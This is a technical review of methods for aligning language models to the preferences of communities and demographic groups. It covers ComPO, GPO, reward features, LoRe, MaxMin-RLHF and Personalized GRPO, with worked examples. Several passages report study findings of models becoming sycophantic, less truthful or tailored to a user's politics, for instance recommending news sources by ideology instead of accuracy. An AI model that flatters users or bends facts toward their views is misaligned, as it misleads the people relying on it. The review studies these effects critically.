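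The human evidence for the weights is thin. Li and colleagues checked whether comments with more of a highly weighted attribute got more votes in r/AskHistorians. The correlation was 0.12 for verbosity, which they measured by length, and 0.10 for stimulation, which four annotators rated. It was slightly negative for security and power, which had low weights. The correlations are in the expected order, but the annotators rated only 100 pairs per attribute, and a correlation of 0.10 could easily arise by chance in a sample that small.

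PrefPalette only ranks existing comments. A developer could use it as the reward model in RLHF, but Li and colleagues have not tried this, and high accuracy does not guarantee that it would work.

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained one reward model on Reddit conversations alone and another that also received the subreddit's name and the time of posting. The extra information made vote predictions more accurate. But when they used each reward model to train Falcon 1B, a small language model, the version trained with the more accurate reward model was more toxic, more inclined to agree with users regardless of the facts, and worse at recognising humour than the other. Results for a second model, Pythia 1B, were mixed.

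Scott and Roberts think their reward model used the subreddit name and the time to predict success without learning what makes a reply suit a conversation. The model scores one comment at a time, so it can give a high score to every comment from a subreddit where users upvote generously. ComPO should be less vulnerable to this because both answers in a pair come with the same subreddit name, so any bonus that depends only on the name cancels out of the loss, just as $Z(x)$ does in ordinary DPO.

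ComPO has no such protection if voters reward falsehoods. Scott and Roberts used the reward model that was given only conversations to train six language models on ordinary chat prompts, and all six became less truthful on a test of common misconceptions. When they trained on Reddit conversations instead, three models became less truthful and three became more truthful.

### Echo chambers and dissenting members

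In Kumar and colleagues' test, one r/Conservative user asked for a news source that was right about 90% of the time. The DPO model recommended CNN, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the BBC, among others. ComPO recommended *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. All three annotators preferred ComPO's answer, which the subreddit would probably have upvoted more. But the user had asked about accuracy, and a news source's accuracy doesn't depend on the politics of the person asking.

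Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that follows a community's preferences can learn its prejudices, reinforce an echo chamber and deepen social divisions. It can also marginalise members who disagree with the majority, because ComPO treats a community's votes as if they expressed one shared preference. Ruth may want conservative arguments about the New Deal and still want to know which newspaper makes the fewest mistakes, but the model cannot learn this from the label "r/Conservative".

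In reply, the ComPO paper describes its method as a prototype and argues that a deployed system should combine several approaches. Such a system could present a range of views on contested questions, let users see and control how it personalises, and use information about the individual as well as the community. These suggestions are sensible, but ComPO implements none of them, and some would conflict with its training objective. For example, an answer that presents several views fairly may get fewer upvotes in a partisan subreddit than one that takes the members' side.

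A better defence is that the unconditioned model is not neutral either. Kumar and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to be relatively liberal and to reflect men's voices more than women's. They suggest this is why ComPO did particularly well in r/Conservative and r/AskWomen. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) also list better service for marginalised groups as a benefit of personalisation, and polarisation as a risk. They write mainly about individuals but note that models for small communities share many of these benefits and risks.

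Assistants already adapt to users' politics without any community training. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) studied ten language models and reports that their answers on contentious topics moved towards a user's stated ideology. A label can be enough to cause this shift. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model given only a user's identity has to rely on a stereotype to work out which opinion to agree with.

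Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tested what preference training adds. They generated artificial preferences from American survey data, labelled each one as a Democrat's or a Republican's, and trained models on an equal mixture of the two. This is close to ComPO, with parties in place of subreddits. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, switching the label changed Mistral-7B's answer 19% to 24% of the time, but changed Qwen2.5-1.5B's only 3% to 4% of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run.

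They also trained separate copies of a model on feedback that was 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. Qwen's two copies differed most, giving different answers to 41% of the questions, while Mistral's differed on 12%. Some of these differences may be random, since two copies trained on the same feedback would also differ a little. But in every run, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers more popular with Democrats.

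Mixing the two groups' feedback reduced the divergence. In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the copies disagreed on 32% of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 4% when both learned from the whole population. But mixing restores the pooled preferences that ComPO was meant to replace, so a developer can't get the full benefit of adapting to communities and also avoid all the divergence. Törnberg and colleagues measured only how models' answers changed. An experiment with artificial preferences can't show whether such answers would make readers more partisan.

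### Setting bounds on personalisation

Kirk and colleagues propose limiting personalisation at three levels, an idea they first set out in 2023. No level can override one above it. At the top, the law forbids some outputs, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide, whatever the user prefers. Each provider then sets its own limits. One might let users have a model with far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only centrist positions. Users decide everything else, such as the style and reading level of answers.

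The Fox News recommendation would be legal, so this scheme would leave it up to the provider. A provider could require answers about accuracy to be the same for everyone, or require the model to mention sources from across the political spectrum. The scheme doesn't determine which rule is right, and Kirk and colleagues accept that any choice of bounds is a contentious value judgement. The scheme also has no separate level for a community of users. If a provider allows a model tuned to r/Conservative, someone still has to decide whether the subreddit's moderators, its most active voters or each member can change what the model has learned.

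Applying such limits to ComPO would be difficult, because an upvote can reward a comment's tone, politics and factual claims together. A provider that wants to adopt r/Conservative's preference for short answers but not its choice of news sources has to separate the two. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes preferences about style from values and from knowledge about the user, but vote totals don't show which of these a voter was rewarding. PrefPalette's attributes might help separate them, and Li and colleagues suggest filtering for particular preferences or values. But the 19 attributes do not include factual accuracy, so a filter based on them could adjust how much a model defers to tradition but could not detect that its advice about newspapers was wrong.

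## Learning a new group's preferences from few examples

ComPO can use the label "r/AskHistorians" because its training data included votes from that subreddit. The name of a new subreddit would add little information beyond what its words suggest. The developer could retrain the model after collecting enough votes, but a small community may never produce enough. One solution is to train a model to infer any group's preferences from a few of its judgements. Another is to describe every group by a short list of numbers, so that only those numbers have to be estimated for a new group.

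### Group Preference Optimization

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) started this line of work. Its method, GPO, leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small transformer, the type of neural network that language models use. The added transformer predicts how much a group will like an answer.

Each judgement given to GPO pairs an embedding $e$ of a question and one possible answer with the group's score $v$ for that answer. The language model produces the embedding by averaging its internal representations of all the words in the question and answer. In a survey, the score is the share of the group that chose the answer, so if 70% of Nigerians pick an option, its score for Nigeria is 0.7.

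Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the training groups at random.
2. Split its judgements at random into $m$ examples and a remainder.
3. Show GPO the examples with their scores, and the remainder with the scores blanked out.
4. Adjust GPO so that it gives the hidden scores a higher probability.

In symbols, GPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\Big[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(v_i^g \,\big|\, e_i,\; e_1,v_1^g,\dots,e_m,v_m^g\big)\Big],$$

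where $g$ is the group and $n$ is its number of judgements. Because the groups keep changing, GPO can't do well by memorising any one of them. It has to learn how some of a group's answers predict the others. For a new group, the developer supplies a few scored answers and trains nothing further.

A developer can steer the language model by having it write several answers and keeping the one GPO scores highest, a procedure called best-of-n. GPO can also serve as the reward model in RLHF. Zhao and colleagues describe both options but test neither. Their experiments measure only how well GPO predicts answers to multiple-choice surveys in English.

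The surveys covered 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries. With 15 or 20 examples from each new group, GPO's predictions were 7.1% closer to the American groups' real answers than those of the best alternative, which was a language model fine-tuned to read the same examples. For countries, GPO's lead over the second-best method was 8.4%. Describing the group to GPO in words made its predictions slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues suspect that such a small module lacks the world knowledge to interpret a description of an unfamiliar group.

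These tests were easier than they sound. All the groups answered the same questions, so GPO had already seen how other groups answered the questions it was tested on. The American groups also overlap, so a model trained on Democrats has already learned from many of the people in the "liberals" group. And each of the 15 examples reports how a whole group answered a question, which requires answers from far more than 15 people, so 15 votes from a new subreddit would provide much less information.

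The test on individuals avoids this last problem. Zhao and colleagues took 100 people from each of 15 surveys and used 12 of each person's answers to predict another 18. GPO beat the alternatives on all 15 topics. Each survey covered a single topic, such as guns, so the 12 answers were probably quite informative about the other 18.

GPO assumes that opinions correlate in a new group as they did in the training groups. Suppose every training group that favoured lower taxes also favoured stricter drug laws, but a new libertarian group wants lower taxes and legal drugs. If the examples from this group are all about taxes, GPO will wrongly predict that it favours stricter drug laws. A few examples about drugs might correct this, but the developer would have to know to ask for them.

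*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from surveys to open-ended answers. The language model itself takes a few of a user's preference pairs as input before answering that user's next question. It was trained on artificial users with DPO or a similar loss called IPO. In a study with 50 real people, its win rate was 68% against the original model and 72% against one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

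Some of that lead may not come from personalisation. In a test on artificial users, the personalised model won 82.6% of comparisons with the original model, but a model given ordinary IPO training, apparently without any user's examples, won 72.4%. The human study did not include an ordinary IPO model.

### Warmth, brevity and three comparisons

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, take the second approach. Their reward model gives every answer several scores, called reward features, and each user or group $h$ has a weight for each feature:

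$$r_h(x,y)=w_{h,1}\,\phi_1(x,y)+\dots+w_{h,d}\,\phi_d(x,y).$$

The features $\phi$ are the same for everybody. Only the weights $w$ differ, and a negative weight means that the group dislikes the feature.

Suppose there are two features, warmth and brevity, with weights $a$ and $b$. A new forum for bereaved people compares three pairs of answers:

| Pair | Preferred answer's lead in warmth | Its lead in brevity | What the choice suggests |
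|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | $2a>b$ |
| 2 | −1 | +2 | $2b>a$ |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | $a>b$ |

The first two choices are consistent only if the forum likes both warmth and brevity. The third shows that it cares more about warmth than brevity. If none of the choices was a mistake, the three together imply that $b$ is between $a/2$ and $a$.

The developer keeps the features fixed and fits the weights with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which makes this ordinary logistic regression. Since one set of weights can explain all three choices, scaling those weights up always improves the fit, so the loss needs a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of $0.05(a^2+b^2)$, the result is roughly $a=2.1$ and $b=1.5$.

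The forum's reward model can now score new pairs. If one answer leads by 3 in warmth and trails by 2 in brevity, its score is higher by about $3\times2.1-2\times1.5=3.3$, which gives it a 96% chance of being preferred. If it trails by 4 in brevity instead, its chance is only slightly better than even. The three comparisons don't determine which answer the forum would prefer in that case, because some of the weights that fit them give one answer the higher score and some give it to the other.

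In practice, the system learns the features and the training users' weights together, from preference pairs that record who made each choice. A learned feature may not correspond to a quality with a name, such as "warmth". Because the features come from the training users' choices, the approach assumes that a new group's preferences can be described as a combination of features that mattered to those users.

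Barreto and colleagues tested the method mainly on artificial users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length. After ten comparisons from a new user, a model with 32 learned features predicted the user's other choices about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts. The artificial users chose by adding up weighted features, as the method assumes, but real people may not choose this way.

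A second experiment is closer to the case of groups because it used public reward models in place of users, and each reward model reflects the averaged preferences of many real people. With 50 comparisons from a reward model left out of training, the method matched or beat a single shared model in most cases. However, Barreto and colleagues had first removed every example on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test exaggerates how often a shared model goes wrong.

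They also prove a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. When there are many raters, the bound is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{within}}/n+V_{\text{between}}}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of raters, $n$ is the number of comparisons from each, and the two $V$ terms measure how much the error varies within one person's choices and between people. More comparisons per person shrink only the first term, while more people shrink both. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest with one comparison from each of as many people as possible. That can't be taken literally as a recipe for learning features, since one choice per person doesn't show which preferences go together. It does suggest that a developer who wants to serve new groups should recruit widely before asking the same people for more.

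*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines the two approaches. A trained network reads a newcomer's examples, much as GPO does, and outputs weights on shared reward functions without any fitting.

### Low-rank reward models and real users

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) independently proposed nearly the same design in *LoRe*, short for low-rank reward modelling. Users' scores for answers can be pictured as a table with a row for every user and a column for every possible answer, with most cells empty. If the table has low rank, every row is a combination of the same few basic rows, so a small number of weights is enough to fill in a new user's row.

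To generate text, Bose and colleagues point to existing methods that train one language model for each basic reward function and combine these models according to a user's weights, so a new user doesn't need a new language model.

LoRe also requires a user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so it models each newcomer's preferences as a weighted average of the basic reward functions. Ruth wants long answers in r/AskHistorians, which would mean a negative weight on a function that rewards brevity. Since LoRe doesn't allow this, it can represent her preference only if another basic function rewards length, and it learns one only if some training users wanted long answers too.

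In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested LoRe on artificial users with opposed tastes. With a single basic function, LoRe predicted the users' choices correctly 51% of the time, while a version that allows negative weights did so 89% of the time. LoRe needed a second function to match that result.

The results on real people are less encouraging. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe reached 71% accuracy for new users in PRISM, against 61% for a single reward model. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce accuracies that high. They report that Bose and colleagues attributed the published figures to a bug in how the released code prepared the data. In a corrected run on 200 people from Community Alignment, LoRe scored about three points below the general reward model it started from. Its accuracy was 99.5% on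 its training pairs but only 61% on new ones.

Eldagla and colleagues' own method splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

$$w_u=\bar w+\delta_u.$$

The personalised model beat the general reward model by three points, but all of the gain came from the shared weights $\bar w$. Setting every user's personal part $\delta_u$ to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For 60 people left out of training, fitting a personal part never helped, and fitting it from only five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

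The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So either the real differences between these users are weaker than the artificial one, or they don't take the form of weights on shared features. For example, Ruth's differences depend on the forum she is in, and a single set of weights would average them out.

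Eldagla and colleagues fitted weights only to individuals, so their results don't show whether the larger amount of data from a whole community would help.

### How varied the training users must be

If all the training users want the same things, shared features can't reveal what else a newcomer might want. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, offers a theorem about how much variety is enough. A system repeatedly meets a user, offers answers, sees which one the user picks, and retrains. Its regret is the total reward that users lose because the system's top-ranked answer is not their real favourite. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

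- Every user's scores are weighted sums of the same features, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two answers.
- The system searches a bounded set of candidate models that contains the true one.
- For practically every prompt, each user has one best answer, which leads the next best by at least a fixed margin.
- The set of users is finite, and the same users keep coming back.

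Users must be diverse enough that their weights, taken together, reveal every difference in the features that could change somebody's best answer. If they are, regret stops growing, meaning the system eventually stops making mistakes. If they aren't, then according to Kang's second theorem, regret grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any system that stays reasonably close to the reference model.

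A simpler test is sufficient on its own. With two features, it is enough that two users weigh warmth and brevity in different proportions.

The claim that diversity is necessary has a problem, because the condition seems never to fail under the theorem's own assumptions. It would fail only if two candidate models gave every user almost the same scores but disagreed about someone's best answer. The fixed margin rules this out, since a tiny change in scores can't overturn a clear lead. The second theorem therefore seems never to apply. Kang's result for data collected in advance also reaches its fast rate without assuming diversity.

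This makes sense for returning users, because a difference that doesn't show up in any of their scores can't change what any of them should receive. The same difference can matter a great deal to a new user, but the theorem doesn't cover new users because it assumes a fixed set.

Suppose every training group cares twice as much about warmth as about brevity. Their choices then depend only on $2\times\text{warmth}+\text{brevity}$, and a model can fit all of them with that one feature. Now a forum for emergency plumbers joins, with a weight of −1 on warmth and 2 on brevity. Its members compare two answers, the first of which scores 1 higher on warmth and 2 lower on brevity. The answers tie on the learned feature, since $2\times1-2=0$, so the model predicts an even split whatever weight it gives that feature for the plumbers. Their real scores differ by $-1\times1+2\times(-2)=-5$, so the plumbers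 would choose the shorter, colder answer 99% of the time.

More comparisons from the plumbers won't help while the features stay frozen, because any weight multiplied by zero is still zero. The developer must either retrain the features, which takes far more data than fitting a few weights, or have included a group with unusual priorities from the start. Variety alone isn't enough, though, because a model can apply what it learned from one user to another only if the two have something in common. For this reason, Singh and colleagues regenerated their artificial users' preferences when the users disagreed too much.

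## Choosing one model for several groups

A developer may know what several groups want and still have to give them all the same answer. Someone who uses an assistant without logging in brings no group label, and a public service may have to tell everybody the same thing. Even when the model receives a label, one set of weights usually serves every group, so the groups compete over what the model learns. The developer then has to choose an aim. Four are common:

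- The highest average satisfaction across all users.
- The best possible result for the worst-off group.
- Matching the spread of views, so that the model expresses each view as often as a group's members hold it.
- Balanced learning, so that each group's feedback changes the model to a similar degree during training.

Suppose 80% of users want short answers and 20% want long ones. Answer A is short, B is long and C is in between. On a scale from 0 to 1, the majority rates them 1.0, 0.2 and 0.7, and the minority rates them 0.1, 1.0 and 0.7.

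| What the model does | Majority's satisfaction | Minority's satisfaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Always gives B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Always gives C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Gives A 80% of the time and B 20% | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Gives A to the majority and B to the minority | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Answer A gives the highest average, and C gives the best result for the worst-off group. A model that matches the spread of favourite answers sometimes gives A and sometimes B, but never C, because C is nobody's favourite. The last row is best for everyone, but it is possible only if the user's group is known. Balanced learning concerns the training process, so it doesn't select an answer.

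### The highest average

The argument for using the average is that someone who did not know which group they would belong to would expect 0.82 from A and only 0.70 from C. This argument assumes, however, that a rating of 1.0 means the same to everybody. If the minority's feelings are three times as strong as its ratings suggest, C has the highest average. Preference pairs reveal little about strength of feeling, so a developer often can't tell which case applies.

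Training for the whole population can also leave some groups worse off than no training would. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, studied this using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, then used the comparisons to choose how often to serve each coffee. One method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a set of serving frequencies that no other permitted set would beat in a vote of the whole population.

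They then checked six overlapping groups, including ones based on age and coffee expertise. For each group, they divided the satisfaction from its own best fixed mixture by the satisfaction it got. This ratio, called distortion, is 1 when a group does as well as it would with its best fixed mixture. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 when everyone got a coffee at random. Training had raised average satisfaction but lowered it in several groups.

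### The worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take their aim from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which tells a society to make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. The method doesn't need group labels. Like Park and colleagues' algorithm for hidden types, it fits the groups and their reward models together. Reinforcement learning follows. In each round, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model using that group's rewards alone.

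In the 80/20 example, a model that always gives A leaves the minority at 0.1, so the first rounds make B and C more likely. If the model moves so far towards B that the majority becomes the worse-off group, the next rounds favour A and C. The model should eventually settle on C, which is better for the worst-off group than any mixture of A and B, since the best mixture gives both groups only 0.58.

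To show why this might be needed, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on two simulated groups with opposed preferences. With equal numbers in each group, the model predicted one group's choices 70% of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, worse than guessing. They then used reward models to train a language model, Tulu2-7B, and measured its win rate against the original. These are the results for the group that became the minority, in three pairs of groups:

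| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, equal groups | Single reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal numbers of each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. It shows gains of 8, 2 and 3 points, measured on only 50 test instructions. It is encouraging that the larger groups had no noticeable losses, but GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results.

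In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. These preferences don't conflict, because a review can be both. The experiment shows that training on pooled preferences can neglect a minority needlessly. It doesn't show how much a majority should give up when preferences do conflict.

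The worst-group rule can greatly lower other groups' satisfaction for a small gain to the worst-off group. If we add a tiny third group that dislikes every option, rating A at 0.05, B at 0.10 and C at 0.06, the rule now selects B, because B's lowest rating is 0.10 and C's is 0.06. The majority's satisfaction falls from 0.7 to 0.2, while the third group's rises by 0.04.

### Compromises between the average and the minimum

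Park and colleagues proposed a formula with an adjustable parameter $\alpha$. Their version gives every group the same weight, but one can also weight each group $g$ by its share of users, $w_g$:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_g w_g\,e^{\alpha r_g}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the average, and as $\alpha$ becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest group's reward. In the 80/20 example, the best answer changes from A to C when $\alpha$ is about −1.5. The formula doesn't determine $\alpha$, so the developer still has to decide how much the worst-off group matters.

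Another compromise multiplies the groups' rewards, so a very low reward for one group sharply lowers the product. *TriAlign* (2026) adds the logarithm of this product to the average reward. The products for A, B and C are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.49, which favours C.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared three rules: the average across groups, the minimum, and an adaptive rule that gives every group some weight but gives more to groups with low past rewards. They trained three small models to predict survey answers from different countries and from American demographic groups. The adaptive rule improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging.

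The minimum rule often failed to help the worst-off group, which is its purpose. On the country survey, the worst-off country ended with a lower score under the minimum rule than under the adaptive rule for all three models. Srewa and colleagues point out that the minimum rule discards every other group's rewards at each step, and those rewards may contain information that would help the worst-off group too. The minimum rule did better in some cases. On one of the American tasks, the smallest model had a higher average under the minimum rule (0.823) than under the adaptive rule (0.780). The target answers came from another model's predictions of each group's views, so errors in those predictions could affect all the scores.

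### When the model sees the group label

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group aim to DPO. They put the group's name or description in the prompt and minimise the largest of the groups' losses:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains group $g$'s preference pairs.

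As with ComPO, a sufficiently flexible model that is given the label could serve both groups perfectly just by minimising the average loss. The worst-group rule matters when training doesn't achieve this, for instance because one group has little data or its preferences are harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues accept that their method has no significant advantage when the groups have equal amounts of data and their preferences are about equally hard to learn.

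Each round, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of the group's loss, so groups with persistently high losses gain influence. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, and their losses stay at 0.4 and 0.7. With a step size of 1, the second group has 57% of the weight after one round and 82% after five. These weights scale each update to the language model, with a correction so that small groups aren't disadvantaged.

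Ramesh and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using IPO instead of DPO. Compared with ordinary IPO, their method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap in losses between countries. If they number the countries in the order they list them, the two worst-served were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data, so a group can be badly served without being small.

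In this test, the preferred answer was always the country's most popular option, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. The model therefore learned nothing about people in the country who chose a less popular option.

Brodkey and colleagues object that limiting the largest loss may still leave the other groups far from their own best results. The DPO loss makes this problem worse, because it depends on how much a group's members disagree. If a group splits 60/40 on every pair, its loss cannot fall below about 0.67, whereas the loss of a group that splits 90/10 could fall to 0.33. Suppose training has brought these losses to 0.67 and 0.60. The algorithm keeps adding weight to the first group, which has nothing left to gain, while the second is far from its best. Careless voting has the same effect as disagreement, so a group with noisy data can receive weight that would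 help other groups more.

### Matching the spread of views

Sometimes a developer wants the model to show how opinions vary, for example to estimate how a population would respond to a new policy. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, introduce Group Distributional Preference Optimization for this purpose. The model first chooses a belief $b$, such as "somewhat good", and then writes an answer that expresses it:

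$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_b p(b\mid x)\,p(y\mid b,x).$$

One part of the loss compares the model's probabilities for the beliefs with their frequencies in the group. The other part is the DPO loss with the belief included in the input. If 80% of a group approves of a policy and 20% disapproves, the first part teaches the model to choose approval 80% of the time, and the DPO part teaches it to write a good answer expressing either belief. Including the belief in the input lets the model distinguish the two kinds of preference pair, as including the subreddit's name does in ComPO.

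Yao and colleagues tested the method on artificial conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote from survey questions. They measured how far the model's distribution of beliefs was from the real one, where 0 is a perfect match. For the United States, Pythia-2.8B scored 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.352 after ordinary DPO and 0.068 after the new method. The results for Pakistan and South Africa were similar. Ordinary DPO thus undid much of what the model had learned about minority views during supervised fine-tuning.

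These distances are based on the beliefs the model states before it answers. GPT-4o judged that only 58% of the American model's answers contained the stated belief. This was better than the 47% for the other two methods, but the views in the answers may match the population much less closely than the stated beliefs do.

The method also needs a separate model for each group and data that record each person's belief. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring missing beliefs from what people write. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a way to represent groups in proportion to their size without knowing which group each person belongs to.

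Matching the spread is a poor aim when a model is answering an individual, as the earlier 60/40 example showed. In the 80/20 example, a model that matches the spread gives the majority a long answer one time in five and the minority a short one four times in five. Matching can also treat a factual question as a matter of opinion. If 20% of a group holds a false belief, a model that matches the group perfectly will state that belief 20% of the time.

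### Balanced learning, and another meaning of "group"

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, a "group" is a set of answers that the model generates for one prompt, not a group of people (*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, 2026). Ramesh and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their own method. Here, "batch" means a set of answers scored together during training.

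GRPO gives each answer in the batch an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this can suppress minority preferences. They illustrate the problem with a majority whose rewards average 0.8 and a minority whose rewards average 0.3. Suppose a batch contains six answers for the majority and two for the minority, and each group's past rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1:

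| Answers | Reward | Advantage within the batch | Advantage against the group's past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for the majority | 0.9 | +0.94 | +1 |
| Three for the majority | 0.7 | +0.10 | −1 |
| One for the minority | 0.4 | −1.15 | +1 |
| One for the minority | 0.2 | −1.99 | −1 |

The answer with a reward of 0.4 is better than the minority usually gets, but comparing rewards within the batch discourages it. Wang and colleagues' method, Personalized GRPO, encourages it by comparing its reward with the minority's own past rewards. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of rewards for each preference group.

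The table describes a system that normalises rewards across a batch that mixes users, which standard GRPO doesn't do. In Wang and colleagues' formula, all the answers in a batch respond to one prompt for one user, so the minority's two answers would be compared only with other answers for the same person.

Standard GRPO can lose a minority's signal for another reason. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) notes that if every answer in a batch gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that batch. Suppose the model generates eight answers at a time, and each either passes or fails. If a preference is hard to satisfy and only 10% of answers pass, all eight fail 43% of the time. If half pass, all eight get the same result less than 1% of the time.

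One measure of the signal's strength is the average absolute advantage. With batches of eight, this is about 0.42 for the hard preference and 0.93 for the one with a 50% pass rate. Using stable past rewards instead raises these figures to 0.60 and 1.00. Personalized GRPO therefore reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it, although Wang and colleagues suggest that it equalises the groups' contributions. The problem affects difficult preferences whether or not they belong to a minority.

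Their main experiment asked Qwen3-8B to predict which film a user would watch next. They clustered users by age, gender and occupation:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Personalized GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |

Variational Preference Learning, which infers each user's hidden preferences, was almost as accurate as Personalized GRPO, but its accuracy varied far more between groups. Personalized GRPO was 3.8 points more accurate than standard GRPO but narrowed the gap between groups by only 1.2 points, so most of its benefit was shared across groups. In another test in the paper, accuracy rose less, from 63.8% to 65.8%. This gain disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned users to clusters at random, which suggests that the original clusters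 captured real differences between users.

The running mean can also lag behind a group's current average reward. If that average climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.6 during training, the mean of all the group's past rewards is 0.45 at the end. An answer that scores 0.5 is then worse than the model's usual answers but still gets a positive advantage. A mean that gave more weight to recent rewards would reduce this problem.

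Balanced learning is attractive because it doesn't require one group to accept a worse answer for another's sake, but training groups equally can still produce unequal results. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used DPO to train a separate model for each demographic group, with the same training budget. Every group's model improved, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened for every attribute, such as income or marital status.

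### Small groups and group boundaries

The worst-group rule is especially sensitive to sampling error in small groups' results. Suppose 20 groups all have a true satisfaction of 0.7, measured with a standard error of 0.1. The lowest measurement will be about 0.51 on average, so the rule will prioritise a group that scored lowest only by chance. The average is much more stable because a small group has little influence on it, but for the same reason, optimising the average can leave a small group badly served.

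The choice of groups can matter as much as the choice of aim. Suppose the developer groups the users in the 80/20 example by age, and every age band has the same mix of people who want short and long answers. Each band's average satisfaction is then 0.82 with A and 0.70 with C, so the worst-group rule selects A. The people who want long answers still get only 0.1, but this isn't visible in the averages because every band combines them with people who want short answers.

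Averaging across groups, as Srewa and colleagues do, depends in a different way on how the groups are drawn. If the majority and the minority count equally, the averages for A, B and C are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, so C is chosen. If the developer splits the majority into four equal groups, A's average rises to 0.82 and A is chosen, although nobody's preferences have changed. Weighting each group by its size avoids this but restores the majority's advantage.

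Brodkey and colleagues' method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, compares each group with its own best result and allows groups to overlap. Ruth might count as a graduate, an over-55 and a member of r/AskHistorians. Ten such yes-or-no labels give 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to train for separately. The method instead keeps one mixture of answers for each group and combines the mixtures of all the groups a user belongs to. In the coffee study, it reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08, from 1.28 under Nash learning.

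The developer must name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, so the method can't be used for anonymous visitors. It also needs more comparisons when a group is small, because the main term in its error bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{Tp}$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the group's share of users. For a group with 1% of users, the same accuracy takes about 100 times as many comparisons as for the whole population.

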